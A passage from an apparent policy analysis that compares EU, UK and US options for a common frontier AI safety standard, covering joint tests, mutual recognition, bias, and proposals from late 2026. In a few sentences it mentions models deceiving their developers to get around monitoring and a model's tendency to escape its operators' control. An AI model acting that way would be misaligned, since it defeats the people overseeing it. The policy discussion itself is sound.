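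Britain and the United States work together more closely. In 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share research (UK AISI, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). In July 2026 they published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

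### A shared core with national additions

The three governments could most easily agree on a shared list that covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Each could then add its own requirements. The EU would keep discrimination and privacy, and the US would keep ideological neutrality as a condition of federal purchases. The UK's AISI would have little to add, since the shared list would already cover most of its work. Developers would gain most, because they could submit one set of hacking test results instead of three.

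Loss of control might fit in the core too. The EU already requires developers to assess it, and some American legislators want to include it, though the White House would be harder to persuade. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, defines a "critical safety incident" to include losing control of a model, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

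European rights groups would have reason to fear that companies and governments would do no more than the core requires. Developers and officials with few staff would concentrate on the harms that every government checks, and a company could argue that passing an international standard was enough. Something similar happened within the EU, where the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks but lets companies decide whether to assess discrimination.

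The US fears that additions would become trade barriers. A company that had passed the core would face more work, and perhaps delay, before selling in Europe, and Lutnick has told CAISI to resist "burdensome" foreign rules. The Trump administration has already used trade policy against EU digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. That November Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the US trade representative's office named European companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral, a signatory of the Code. These threats were mainly about online platforms and taxes, but the EU might face similar ones if it fined an American developer over bias.

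An agreed core could even strengthen the American case against further EU requirements. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules ask members to base technical regulations on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the core became such a standard, the US could challenge the EU to justify any requirements that go beyond it. The EU could reply that protecting people from discrimination is a legitimate aim, and that the WTO rules cover goods, which may not include a model that people use over the internet. Stating in the text that the core is only a minimum would reassure Europeans that it doesn't limit their own rules, but it would also confirm the American fear of added requirements.

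### Recognising one another's tests

Under mutual recognition, each of the three would accept the others' test results for any harm it also covers, so they would not need a common list of harms. European and American drug regulators already rely on each other's factory inspections but decide separately whether to approve a medicine. Similarly, the AI Office could use the results of CAISI's tests of a model for hacking, but would decide for itself what to do about them. Companies that deal with several testers would save time. Microsoft has agreements with both AISI and CAISI, and supports shared methods in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

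Secrecy is a serious obstacle. The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, and European officials could not check whether a classified American test met that requirement. The Federation of American Scientists is concerned about the lack of an outside check on the NSA. That concern would be even greater abroad, because foreign officials have no say in how the agency works.

Results can also differ slightly when nobody is hiding anything. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% for building attacks on the Chrome browser. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21% on what appears to be the same test. Different settings might explain the gap, which hardly matters for a general comparison. But if a standard set the limit at 22%, the model would pass on CAISI's earlier result and fail on the joint one.

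Neither AISI nor CAISI has a discrimination test that the AI Office could recognise. The nearest American equivalent is in the Energy Department's contracts, which require vendors to test for demographic bias. A company could include those results in its Model Report to the AI Office, which might save some work. Mutual recognition would fail altogether if developers could choose the most lenient tester and the other two governments had to accept the result.

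### A common procedure with an open list

The network has made most progress on shared procedure. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests. An evaluator following it would:

1. state the purpose of the evaluation
2. define exactly what it measures
3. choose tests that measure this, and check their quality
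4. decide how to prompt the model and score its answers
5. try to bring out the model's full ability
6. run the tests, track the results and correct errors.

This procedure does not depend on which harm the evaluator has chosen. It would suit all three governments, because the guidance builds on a NIST draft, AISI coordinates the network, and the guidance cites the Code's requirements for evaluations in a footnote. The Code also refers to the network.

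But the network's guidance leaves out two things that a safety standard needs. It does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators cannot use it to decide whether a score is acceptable. It also excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The salary gap and a model's tendency to escape its operators' control are both propensities. The common procedure is therefore currently most useful for measuring abilities such as hacking, where the three governments already agree. The network's members intend to write more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

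International standards bodies have taken a similar approach. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard from 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI and assess its effects on individuals and society, but organisations identify the risks themselves. In the US, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo has proposed a law under which CAISI would define best practice for any specified category of risk, including privacy. Companies that met it would gain protection from liability under state law for that category, which would give them a reason to accept a longer list of risks.

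Rights groups could object that an open list would not require anyone to test for discrimination. Buyers might also misunderstand what a company had tested, because a developer that used the procedure to test for hacking and one that used it to test for bias could both truthfully advertise that they had followed the international standard.

### One full list

A full common list would include every harm that any of the three takes seriously. People whom a model treats unfairly would gain most, because every developer would have to check for bias. Companies would also have a single list to work from. The governments came fairly close to this in the Bletchley Declaration, which covered bias as well as weapons but required no tests.

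If a shared standard made discrimination a compulsory frontier risk, the Trump administration would object and the British government would have to reverse its decision about AISI's focus. European officials would probably resist a requirement for ideological neutrality, because they would expect American officials to use it against rules on illegal content.

The governments might still agree on the wording, since each could accept a duty to avoid "bias" and understand it differently. They would disagree again when someone had to write the test. A European evaluator would change the candidate's name, while an American might change the political slant of the question. As the comparison of their rules on bias showed, a model could often pass both tests, so the list could include two separate harms. The governments would then argue about thresholds and about how much each should pay to test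 for a harm it does not consider a safety matter.

### The proposals of late 2026

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, politicians and companies proposed several plans, most of which resemble the shared core. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

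European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the call, but Britain, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories. Four days after publication, 26 countries had signed, but the US and China still had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). In October, the EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Henna Virkkunen had pledged to keep seeking international agreement despite American resistance.

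The signatories wrote about safety, security and human control but did not mention bias. They did say companies must develop AI in line with international law, which includes human rights treaties, and this leaves some room to add rights later. Von der Leyen's signature suggests the Commission can support a global text on severe risks if the EU's own rules remain in place.

Burnham is pursuing a separate agreement through the G20, called the Manchester Compact. It would cover human control, outside checks and incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss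 of control over AI but needs the support of the US and China. Britain and Norway have agreed to exchange testing practices and work towards "more complementary and interoperable" governance, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out these plans, creates no legal obligations.

Rival developers will sign a common text when it is voluntary. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that, in a Paris declaration on 9 November, governments and leading AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for developing AI responsibly, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges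 from major frontier model developers*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The essay's examples of harm are cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic had published a more exact list of risks in June, when it asked Congress to require independent tests for the most powerful models. The four categories in that proposal were biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development (Quartz, 2026), so discrimination was not included.

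In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman avoided the problem of choosing harms by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a limit needs no list of harms at first, although someone would need one to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. It would not address the salary gap, which also appears in small models.

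Companies also have an interest in the rules they propose. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A standard limited to the harms developers already test for would require little more of them. But the Code and Californian law cover the same harms, so the companies did not choose them merely to suit themselves.

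### Is scope the main obstacle?

The three governments all consider hacking dangerous, but they have no common standard for it. The EU has a legal duty to assess it, Britain has voluntary tests, and the US has voluntary tests with a secret framework. This supports the view that sovereignty, competition and the capacity to enforce rules are bigger obstacles to a common standard than disagreement over scope.

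Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that international agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. They also cite Chatham House researchers who think meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been a small test of that prediction, and it led to calls for common rules but not to a binding agreement. The US will still cooperate on its own terms. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, although the two countries disagree about rights much more deeply than the US and Europe do.

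Competition also divides Europeans. In 2025 Germany's digital ministry was discussing with the Commission how to reduce overregulation, and the Swedish prime minister had called for a pause in applying the rest of the AI Act, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Governments with such worries would hesitate to give up American investment for a safety standard that covers more harms.

Even if the three agreed on a standard, they would need enough staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Developers could go ahead with release if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. Another draft law would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, and put it in charge of a system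 of independent auditors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organisations would judge whether each large developer's plan for reducing catastrophic risk was adequate, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Either law would make the US better able to judge developers, but neither would require it to accept a European judgment.

Differences in scope still cause problems when governments want to cooperate. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of incident rules which found that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the AI Act. Officials on both sides could agree to share reports and then find that they had collected different kinds of incident. For discrimination, scope is the first obstacle, because the US and UK testing bodies do not accept the subject as part of their job, and neither more staff nor a treaty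 on hacking would change that.

A common standard might also develop without an agreement between governments, if companies apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere. Researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues disagree about whether this will happen with the Code. Some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the European paperwork only in Europe. Others think the Code's safety measures change the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view seems right for safeguards that a developer trains into a model. If a company retrained its model to close the salary gap for the AI Office, American users would probably get the corrected version too, unless US officials objected.
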